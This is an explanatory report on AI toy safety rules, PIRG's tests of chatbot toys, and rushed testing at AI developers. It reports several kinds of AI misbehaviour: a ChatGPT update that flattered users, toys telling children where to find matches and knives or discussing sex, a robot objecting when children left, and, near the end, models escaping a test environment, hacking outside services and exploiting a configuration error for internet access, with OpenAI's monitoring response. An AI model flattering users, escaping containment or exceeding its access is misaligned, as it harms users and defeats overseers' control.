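The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks and keep a technical file on it. They must consider whether the product's functions can learn or change. The regulation's preamble mentions the risks that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. National authorities can order a recall. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a test of how a product converses or require an outside laboratory to perform one.

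Toys remain under a 2009 directive until 2030. Under that directive, a manufacturer can assess its own toy if published European standards cover the relevant risks. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the toy. The new Toy Safety Regulation keeps this basic arrangement and requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from digital toys. The effect of this requirement will depend on whether somebody writes a good standard for it in the next three and a half years.

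The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers security against attackers, puts internet-connected toys that speak or film in a stricter class. Manufacturers of these toys can assess their own security only if they follow recognised standards. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting it. Rules for radio equipment already impose some security requirements on connected toys. These laws could cover a stranger taking over a toy bear's microphone, but they mostly don't address terrible advice from a bear that nobody has hacked.

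The AI Act places two relevant legal duties on companies, but neither comes with an inspection before sale. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that exploit a child's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

The Act's demanding requirements, such as risk management, accuracy testing and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. AI in a toy counts as high-risk only if the toy needs an outside assessment under toy law and the AI is either a safety component of the toy or a regulated product in its own right. Many toys don't need an outside assessment, and it is debatable whether a chatbot is a safety component, although the definition includes parts whose failure endangers health. The 2026 amendments postponed these product rules from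 August 2027 to August 2028.

### One plush owl in two markets

A plush owl for four-year-olds might have a microphone, a speaker, a rechargeable battery and Wi-Fi, and its maker might run a general-purpose AI model through developer access.

To sell the owl in the United States, the maker must send samples to an accepted laboratory. Technicians there pull at the seams and eyes, examine the stuffing, test for lead and other metals, and check the battery and the speaker's loudness. The maker must also sign its certificate, add a tracking label, make sure the radio meets federal communications rules, and arrange parental consent for data collection. The maker may then sell the owl even if nobody has tested the toy's conversation.

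In Europe the maker runs similar physical tests against European standards, though it can often do the assessment itself. It also checks the owl against the radio security requirements, prepares a technical file and applies the CE mark to declare that the owl complies. A conscientious maker would include dangerous conversations in its risk analysis, but a less careful one could write just a paragraph about content filters, and an authority might never ask to see it.

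| What could go wrong | Who checks before sale in the US | Who checks before sale in the EU, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An eye comes off | Accepted laboratory | Maker, or an independent body if standards don't cover the risk |
| The battery overheats | Accepted laboratory | Maker, or an independent body if standards don't cover the risk |
| A stranger takes over the microphone | No general federal test | Maker, or an independent body if it doesn't follow the standards |
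| The company records a child without consent | Maker | Maker |
| The owl explains how to light a match | Nobody has to | Maker, under a general duty and with no set test |

The gap grows after the sale if, for example, the maker replaces the owl's model with a cheaper one through an update. American rules require new testing when a material change could affect whether a toy meets the standard. Changing the model doesn't affect the seams, so the old certificate remains valid even though the owl may now talk quite differently. Under European law, the maker is expected to keep its risk analysis current, but it again does this work itself.

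If the same company put the chatbot in a bedside lamp for adults, it would also avoid the American requirement for laboratory testing. A retailer might insist that the lamp be electrically safe, but no one would have to check whether the chatbot gives sensible answers.

### When lawsuits replace tests

The threat of a lawsuit can also push a company to test. That threat is greater if a chatbot counts as a product, because an injured person may then be able to win by showing that the chatbot was defective, without proving that the company was careless. The company has a much stronger defence if the chatbot's answers count as speech.

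The leading American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

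For the plush owl, a missing age check or a filter that gradually fails in long conversations looks like a design defect, while the advice about matches looks more like an idea. But a missing filter is harmful only because of the words it lets through, so the two are hard to separate, and a higher court could draw the line elsewhere. No higher court ruled on the question in Garcia's case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other families have made similar claims, including the parents of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI in California in August 2025.

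Character Technologies, which entered bankruptcy in October 2026, also illustrates Shavell's point about firms that can't pay. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the business. They worried that the company's limits on children's access were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

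European law is clearer about software. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, expressly counts software and AI systems as products. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. Weak pre-sale rules therefore also make it harder for a family to win a claim, because there are fewer breaches they can cite.

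The directive raises a puzzle similar to the American one, because under its preamble information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The directive does cover the software that produces a talking owl's bad advice, but a company could still argue that the fault lies in the information.

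### Is existing law enough?

Feldman has made most of the arguments that toy companies could use to oppose new rules. He said that the agency had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children, and that it already has enough power over physical hazards. COPPA deals with data. For any new requirements, he preferred standards that industry develops with consumer groups and technical experts, because they can keep pace with the technology. An updated toy standard can become mandatory without a new Act of Congress.

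This is partly persuasive, because a small agency of product engineers seems an odd choice to decide what a teddy bear may say about death or religion. But the lack of recorded injuries is weaker evidence than it sounds. Injury surveillance relies heavily on hospital records, which capture burns and swallowed batteries well. A doctor treating a burned child may never learn that a toy suggested playing with matches, and a frightened child may not see a doctor. Feldman also asked for industry standards that fit the agency's reading of its powers, so a new section on conversation might never become binding.

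Critics add that companies have a conflict of interest. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) includes the quotation, "We cannot rely on corporations to make decisions on the safety of products." California and New York have responded with moratoria. In February 2026, Maryland legislators instead proposed a bill that would create the missing test. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland’s AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), manufacturers would have to complete a child safety assessment before selling an AI toy, and a state panel would conduct independent audits. Violations could cost up to $50,000 each.

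Such a test is harder to write than one for seams. A laboratory can pull a seam with a fixed force and see whether it rips, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a toy says something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000. If the conversations are independent, 100 test conversations would have about a 10% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would take roughly 3,000. Some of those conversations would need to be long, since PIRG found that filters weaken as a conversation goes on. The laboratory would also have to start again whenever the company changed the model.

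## What happened when chatbots were put into toys?

No American law required anyone to test what an AI toy says, so in 2025 PIRG bought four and tested them by talking to them. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio, has no connection to the chatbot of the same name. Miko 3 is a $199 robot on wheels with a face on its screen. Robot MINI, a $97 robot, couldn't stay online long enough for a full test.

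### The first tests

The researchers asked the three working toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They raised some subjects early in a conversation and others in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also tested how the toys reacted when the researchers said they were leaving, and checked the privacy features and parental controls. The toys' answers varied between tries, so Murray and colleagues present their findings as a sample and give no failure rates.

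In short conversations, the toys mostly avoided awkward subjects. Grok changed the topic and Miko 3 suggested asking a grown-up, but both occasionally answered. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, said that matches might be in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Kumma did worse, explaining where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised the child to ask an adult.

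The difference was much bigger in long conversations. Kumma explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the researchers hadn't mentioned, including role play between teachers and students and between parents and children. In one conversation, a researcher moved from the cartoon Peppa Pig to dating and then used the word "kink". Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore.

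PIRG conceded that a child probably wouldn't ask such questions. That makes the problem less likely to occur at home, but the guardrails were still inadequate, since a single word was enough to trigger the bear's inappropriate responses.

OpenAI had already acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". One plausible reason is that a chatbot processes the earlier conversation again before each reply, so the toy maker's instructions become a small part of a long text.

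Miko 3 mostly avoided the problem because it forgot nearly everything between questions. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, it gave no answer. Remembering earlier exchanges makes a toy a more convincing companion, but it also allows the toy's guardrails to fail gradually over a conversation.

Chatbot toys don't have to fail, though. Curio's Grok would chat at length about Norse warriors but still refuse to give the player a weapon. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so Grok may have used technology similar to Kumma's. If it did, much of the difference probably came from the work each toy maker put in.

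Some ordinary faults in AI toys are stronger evidence of light testing than the sexual conversations of FoloToy's Kumma, because even careful testers can miss a rare bad answer. Anyone who tried Miko's screen-time features for an afternoon could have noticed two such faults. Miko sold a subscription with screen-time limits, but the limits applied only to part of the phone app, and the robot kept working after they were reached. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

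Other behaviour may have been intentional. When a researcher asked to leave, Miko 3 sometimes looked frightened and shook its head. When another said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery rhyme video. PIRG couldn't tell whether the company intended this to keep children playing. A test that only looked for dangerous or explicit words would have missed these responses.

### A week off sale

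PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. A day later, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, as Ars Technica reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit, according to Combs (2025), and resumed sales after about a week.

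A week is plenty of time to fix a known fault, because FoloToy could put PIRG's published questions to the bear and adjust its filters until the bad answers stopped. Finding unknown faults takes longer. Ten people who each held sixteen half-hour conversations a day for five days would complete 800 conversations. If none produced a bad answer, the testers could be 95% confident that the bear fails in fewer than about one such conversation in 270. If 10,000 children each had one half-hour conversation, up to 37 of them could still get a bad answer. The result also covers only the kinds of conversation the testers thought to try.

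Software can do some of this work faster. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, a test of how safely AI models respond to children aged 7 to 11. In part of the test, one AI model plays the child and another grades the answers. A toy maker could run thousands of conversations this way in a week.

But the maker would have to repeat them for every model the toy can use. PIRG got its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when Kumma was running a model from the French company Mistral. The choice of models also limits the effect of OpenAI suspending a toy maker, because the maker may switch to another supplier.

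FoloToy seems to have fixed the faults that PIRG found. In December 2025 PIRG reported that the bear no longer taught children about kinks or how to light matches. The bear also did well in PIRG's 2026 tests, but the week-long audit can't be the only reason, since FoloToy had another year to improve it.

A toy maker's announcement of a review is very weak evidence that the toy's problems will be fixed. After PIRG's 2025 tests, the maker of the Alilo bunny told NBC News that it was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". When the bunny failed again in 2026, PIRG concluded that the fix had "proven insufficient", according to Daily Voice.

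### Rules for children and rules for toy makers

OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that its ban on users under 13 covered all its models. Yet at least three of the four toys seemed to rely partly on ChatGPT, and Curio markets its toy Grok to children as young as three. This is consistent with the ban only if the toy company, rather than the child, counts as the user. On that reading, OpenAI's policies require the toy company to "keep minors safe".

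A toy maker can specify in a model's prompt that the user is a small child, information that an ordinary chatbot may lack. Arif and colleagues found that models scored 8.6 to 46.8% higher on safety when a prompt hinted that the speaker was a child. Stating the child's age improved the scores by a further 9.9 to 30.4%. The same model could therefore be safer in a well-designed toy than in a general chatbot app.

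The toy maker still has to give the model those instructions, and a large improvement doesn't guarantee a good score. The models' safety also varied across languages and countries, which matters for toys sold worldwide. KIDBench's youngest age group starts at seven, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles a three-year-old.

If the toy maker has to make the model safe for children, somebody should check that it does. AI companies seem to have done little checking at the start. When PIRG tested developer access in March 2026, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors, Futurism reported.

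PIRG was still able to build its imitation teddy bear on platforms from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. The questions Anthropic asks its customers didn't prevent this, but they may not have been meant to, because Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic can at least use the answers to decide which customers to watch, if the customers answer honestly.

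Google had a stricter rule than OpenAI, but its screening was no better. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that Google bans the use of its developer service in products for under-18s, while OpenAI's policy is more permissive. PIRG could still build a children's bear on Google's platform without being asked a substantive question, and a careless toy maker would have found it easy to join either company's platform.

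PIRG didn't put its imitation bears on sale, so the exercise couldn't show whether later monitoring would have caught them. PIRG also found more than 20 toys whose sellers said they used OpenAI's models. Some of those claims could be false, since a small seller has a reason to claim a link to a well-known company. In its letter to toy makers, Fairplay (2026) also complained that they disclose too little about which models they use. Until toy makers disclose more, even an AI company that wants to enforce its rules may struggle to find all the toys that break them.

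### What changed by the next Christmas

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) covered three companion toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu. It found that 27% of their outputs were not appropriate for children and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". The percentage depends heavily on what the testers asked, and the rate in ordinary play would be lower if they chose questions that were likely to cause trouble. The assessment also considered privacy and emotional attachment, so a toy could be rated poorly even if everything it said was appropriate.

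PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, including at least four it had tested in 2025. Daily Voice and Giella describe the new results.

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Explicit sexual talk in long conversations; directions to knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones |
| Alilo bunny | Explicit sexual answers | Explicit sexual answers again; directions to bleach, knives and plastic bags |
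| Miko 3 | Directions to matches; sometimes objected when the user left | Less likely to object; owner can disable the chatbot |
| Curio's Grok | Firm guardrails in long conversations; always listening | Still always listening |

Kumma and Miko 3 clearly improved. But companies that have had a year of bad publicity are the most likely to fix their products, so these improvements are weak evidence about the rest of the market. Toys from other makers are better evidence, and several did badly. The GoLabs panda explained where to find knives. The Ropet robotic pet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents new photos.

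NBC News ran its own tests and found the talking cat that described massacres. Other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple". Tangermann notes that NBC had reached almost identical conclusions a year earlier.

Only a few companies, not the whole industry, seem to have learned from the publicity. This fits the economics of small manufacturers better than it fits a decline in standards. Murray and colleagues report more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone, too many for journalists and campaigners to correct one at a time.

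Academic research doesn't yet show how often these toys fail in ordinary homes, which is what parents and regulators most need to know. KIDBench tests AI models rather than finished toys. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) examines how children understand and play with AI toys, not how often the toys fail.

Even a low failure rate could affect many families. In a December 2025 survey of 1,004 parents of children aged eight or younger, 15% had bought an AI toy or something similar, and another 10% definitely planned to, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

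### From warnings to bans

Campaigners began by warning parents. In November 2025 more than 150 experts and groups, including the MIT professor Sherry Turkle, endorsed Fairplay's advice not to buy AI toys (Michigan Public, 2025). Companies kept releasing new toys, so a year later a similarly large coalition wrote to Amazon and eBay instead.

The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. In its letter, the coalition asked the two companies to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. It also asked them to warn families who already owned one and offer them refunds.

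Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed California's four-year moratorium in September 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's five-year moratorium on November 24, the day after the coalition's letter, and it takes effect on February 22. A Pennsylvania bill proposed a three-year moratorium.

CapRadio reported that Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader chatbot bill because he thought it would unintentionally ban chatbots for children altogether. The later law deliberately banned chatbot toys, but only for a limited time. Toys may have been an easier target partly because few families would miss a talking toy, while many teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork.

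In mid-November 2026, Amazon was still selling the talking cat that three other retailers had agreed to drop. A few days later, it had removed the products that PIRG flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

By December 3, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands. In *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, Ulanoff (2026) compares the company's new approval rule to the screening it might use for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Amazon also said it wouldn't sell the toys in California once the moratorium began, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

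eBay soon followed with a worldwide ban on chatbot toys for children, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*. As Brinsa points out, neither company has said what will happen to the toys it has already sold. A manufacturer can improve a connected toy remotely, as long as it is still in business and willing to do so. Otherwise a family may not even learn that the shop has removed the product.

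The toy maker Curio replied that it supported clearer industry standards and independent evaluation. Miko, another manufacturer, told Giella that its robot beat leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests. This is a modest achievement, since those models aren't built specifically for five-year-olds, and outsiders can't easily check a company's internal tests. Miko more persuasively pointed out that PIRG's 2026 report found its guardrails the most consistent.

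Amazon nevertheless removed Miko's toys along with those from GoLabs and Alilo. This is defensible as a precaution while Amazon works out how to screen the toys. If it continues to treat the better products like the worst ones, manufacturers will have less reason to improve. Approving toys in advance could solve that problem, but only if Amazon seriously tests their conversation. Rachel Franz of Fairplay said it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future and asked it to make the process transparent. A company can avoid Amazon's rules by selling directly to customers, as FoloToy did with Kumma in 2025.

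### Did AI toys lower a standard?

The best candidate for a lost safety standard comes from an older talking toy, Mattel's Hello Barbie. The doll, released in 2015, sent a child's words to a server that chose a reply from thousands of lines prepared by writers. Mattel could therefore read everything the doll might say before selling it, which was a strong protection against unexpected replies such as advice about knives. The company later withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

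When manufacturers replaced scripts with large language models, they could no longer read every line in advance. The toys could converse much more flexibly, but some manufacturers did too little to replace the old control. No company had to cancel a test for this protection to be lost. This is weaker evidence of decline than a company's records of shorter testing would be, because one doll can't establish what the whole industry used to do.

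In this case, trivial AI products seem to have led to stricter rules. California's law came about ten months after PIRG's first report on AI toys, and New York's law and Amazon's screening came within another three months. The failures of 2026 provoked a much stronger reaction than those of 2025, which suggests that the first scandals had not made people accept badly behaved toys.

Those rules don't yet amount to better testing. A moratorium keeps a toy off the shelves but doesn't define what it must do to return. Senator Padilla described California's moratorium as a "pause button" that gives people time to develop protections. If nobody develops a good conversation test during the pause, the old problem could return when it ends. Outsiders still don't know whether most toy makers test more than they did in 2025.

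Children are probably a special case. Almost everyone agrees that a teddy bear shouldn't discuss bondage with a three-year-old, so campaigners didn't have to persuade people that something had gone wrong. Parents have a strong reason to complain, and a few large retailers can take many toys off sale at once. Adults get less protection, partly because people expect them to look after themselves. Amazon removed the children's toys but kept selling AI companions for adults. An AI agent that occasionally paid the wrong bill would be even less likely to prompt a ban, especially if its owner otherwise found it useful.

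## Have consumer launches shortened testing at the large AI developers?

A small toy maker may sell too few toys to cover the cost of testing them properly. OpenAI can spread the cost of a test over hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, so if it rushes testing, the expense is unlikely to be the reason.

Critics often blame commercial pressure, which can mean two different things. A company may hurry because it wants a consumer product that people will buy and keep using. If so, the haste should show up in everyday features, including ones that don't need better AI, and deadlines should follow events such as phone launches. Or a company may hurry because it is racing other developers to build the most capable model. In that case, the haste should be worst with the strongest models, even if mostly businesses buy them, and deadlines should follow rivals' release dates.

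Hasty testing supports the claim that putting AI in everything lowers safety norms, but only if consumer products are causing the haste. If the race for capability is the cause, OpenAI would be in just as much of a hurry if AI toys didn't exist.

### From six months to a few days

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was well placed to know, but he didn't name a product test that OpenAI had shortened or dropped. He also complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its long-term research.

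More specific reports soon followed about GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released that same month. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. The company had invited employees to the launch party before those tests began. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

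GPT-4o had more testing than that one week. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model for several months before deployment. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4o dates this work from early March to late June 2024, so some of it happened after the first public version came out on May 13. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders tried unfinished versions for weeks, while staff had only days for the formal tests of catastrophic risk.

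The GPT-4o launch is hard to attribute to one kind of pressure. It was partly a consumer launch, since the model was free to use and OpenAI showed it off with a chatty new voice. But Google's schedule seems to have set the deadline. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to announce first.

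In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been cutting the time it allowed for safety testing since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Testers had six months with GPT-4. Staff and outside groups were getting just days with newer models, and some testers had less than a week with the forthcoming o3.

This is better evidence of a falling standard than anything in the toy industry, because it compares the same company at two dates. The main objection is that shorter testing isn't necessarily less thorough. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and software can run thousands of questions in the time a person needs for a few dozen. But automation helps most when testers already know what to ask, and someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

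The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. That explanation fits o3, which OpenAI promoted for its skill at mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI also allowed for competition when it updated its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, that month. It said that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would have to acknowledge the change publicly. The policy lets OpenAI's leaders reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, and a board committee oversees such decisions.

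### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, consumer appeal caused a much more direct problem at OpenAI. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

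OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

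An example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a terrible plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.3 on user feedback, because the user doesn't enjoy it. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight *w* in the total, the two answers score

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

With *w* at 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.58. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering one does, at 0.66 to 0.60. The scores are equal when *w* is one third. Several small changes in favour of pleasing users could therefore each look harmless but together push *w* past that point. OpenAI gave a similar account of its own changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, so its chatbot could have become flattering without anyone at the company wanting that.

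The update then did well in most of OpenAI's tests. It generally scored well on stored questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The small share of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, seemed to like it.

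The A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, since it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had used to train the model to please users.

A few of the expert testers, experienced staff who talked to each new model before launch, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to users' measurable approval than to the testers' vague doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

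The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to the views of staff who try the model by hand. It said problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before everyone else. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had explained little about this one because it expected the effects to be subtle.

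OpenAI doesn't seem to have shortened or cancelled a test in this case, since its launch process had never included one for sycophancy. Consumer pressure did affect how the company judged success, by making popularity part of both the training and the final check. The race for capability explains very little here, because the update was mainly meant to make ChatGPT more pleasant and useful to talk to.

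### Recall, news summaries and Grok

Microsoft, Apple and xAI have each added an AI feature to a product that people already used, and then had to restrict the feature. None of the three features needed the most capable model available at the time.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall as a selling point for a new range of Windows laptops. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds so that owners could search for anything they had seen on the screen. Microsoft planned to ship it in June, switched on by default. But security researchers who examined early versions found that it stored the text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could copy.

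Microsoft normally tests new features on volunteers in its Windows Insider Program. Windows Central reported that the company had kept Recall secret and skipped this step, which makes it a fairly clear case of bypassing usual testing for a consumer launch. The decision was also odd because the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff in May 2024 to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch days before the laptops went on sale. It then encrypted Recall's database, made the feature optional, gave it to the volunteers in November and released it widely in April 2025.

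In October 2024 Apple began using AI to condense groups of iPhone notifications into a single line. In December a summary of BBC alerts falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The line appeared next to the BBC's logo, so readers could easily think the BBC had written it. The BBC complained, and other false headlines followed. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning.

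Outsiders don't know how Apple tested the feature, so they can't tell whether it cut any tests. But Apple did not get news organisations' agreement before rewriting their headlines under their names. Its motive looks commercial, since it was advertising its new iPhones as built for AI. Apple was behind the leading AI developers, but one-line news summaries would have done little to help it catch up.

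**Image editing in Grok.** Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let people use Grok to edit pictures other people had posted, without their permission. Many users told it to undress women, and some told it to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

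X first restricted image editing to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it had blocked all users from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating.

xAI had failed to put in a reliable filter for an obvious kind of abuse, and it had already had a warning. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge tried the "spicy" setting of Grok's video generator, which produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without any request for nudity. xAI had allowed more sexual content than its main rivals from early on, so it is hard to identify a stricter standard that it abandoned. X did have a rule against sexual images made without consent, and the new button made that rule very easy to break. The likely aim was to get people using Grok on X. Elon Musk's dislike of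 restrictions on AI probably mattered too, which neither consumer demand nor the race for capability explains.

### Can a gradual release replace testing?

AI developers have a reasonable defence for releasing products they haven't tested exhaustively. They argue that releasing a model in steps, starting where little can go wrong, teaches them things that laboratory tests can't. OpenAI (2025) listed this "iterative deployment" among the foundations of its safety framework. In its account of the sycophancy update, the company again argued that real use helps it spot subtle problems and learn what matters to people.

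Releasing a chatbot can reveal rare failures that testing misses. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. A team that holds 3,000 test conversations has only about a 3% chance of seeing one. If the company releases the chatbot to 100,000 people who each have ten conversations, it should expect about ten dangerous answers, which may be enough to notice the problem and fix it. If it releases the chatbot to 500 million people at once, and each has ten conversations, it should expect about 50,000. The need to find rare failures therefore justifies only a small release, and only if somebody recognises the failures when they happen.

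| Launch | Who had access when the problem became public | How long until the company withdrew or blocked it | What could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Researchers with early versions | Before general release | A preview for volunteers |
| GPT-4o update | All ChatGPT users | About three days after it reached everyone | A test for flattery |
| Grok image editing | Users of X | Two to three weeks | Asking Grok to undress someone in a photograph |
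| Apple's news summaries | Owners of recent iPhones | About three months from first release | Comparing summaries with old news stories |

Recall is good evidence for gradual release, because outsiders found its flaws as soon as they could look at it. Microsoft's mistake was planning to skip that stage. The later preview gave the company months to work on a safer version.

OpenAI began with a small release of its GPT-4o update, but users liked the fault, so their feedback counted in the update's favour. A gradual release can reveal failures that annoy people, such as wrong answers or crashes, much more easily than ones they enjoy.

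Apple also released the feature gradually, labelling it a beta and offering it in the United States before Britain. In November 2024 the feature wrongly summarised a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu as saying that he had been arrested. A gradual release is meant to reveal such errors early, and this one did, but Apple didn't suspend the news summaries until two months later. Apple could also have found such errors before release by running the feature on thousands of old headlines.

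The defence doesn't fit Grok's image editing. The abuse was predictable, and the stakes were low only for the users editing the images. The women and children pictured hadn't agreed to take part in a trial, and they couldn't get the images back once other people had copied them.

OpenAI has recognised that the argument depends on being able to undo a release. In the summer of 2025, it delayed a model that people could download and run themselves, to do more safety tests. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. By contrast, a company can reverse an update to ChatGPT in a day, which limits the harm from a mistake but perhaps also makes it more tempting to launch first and look for problems afterwards.

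### OpenAI slows down in 2026

OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks in 2026, which suggests that its testing had not simply kept shrinking. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the top danger level in its safety policy, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

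OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded the automated monitoring of models in training. If the monitoring raises a top-level alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to devote that much computing power to monitoring.

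OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

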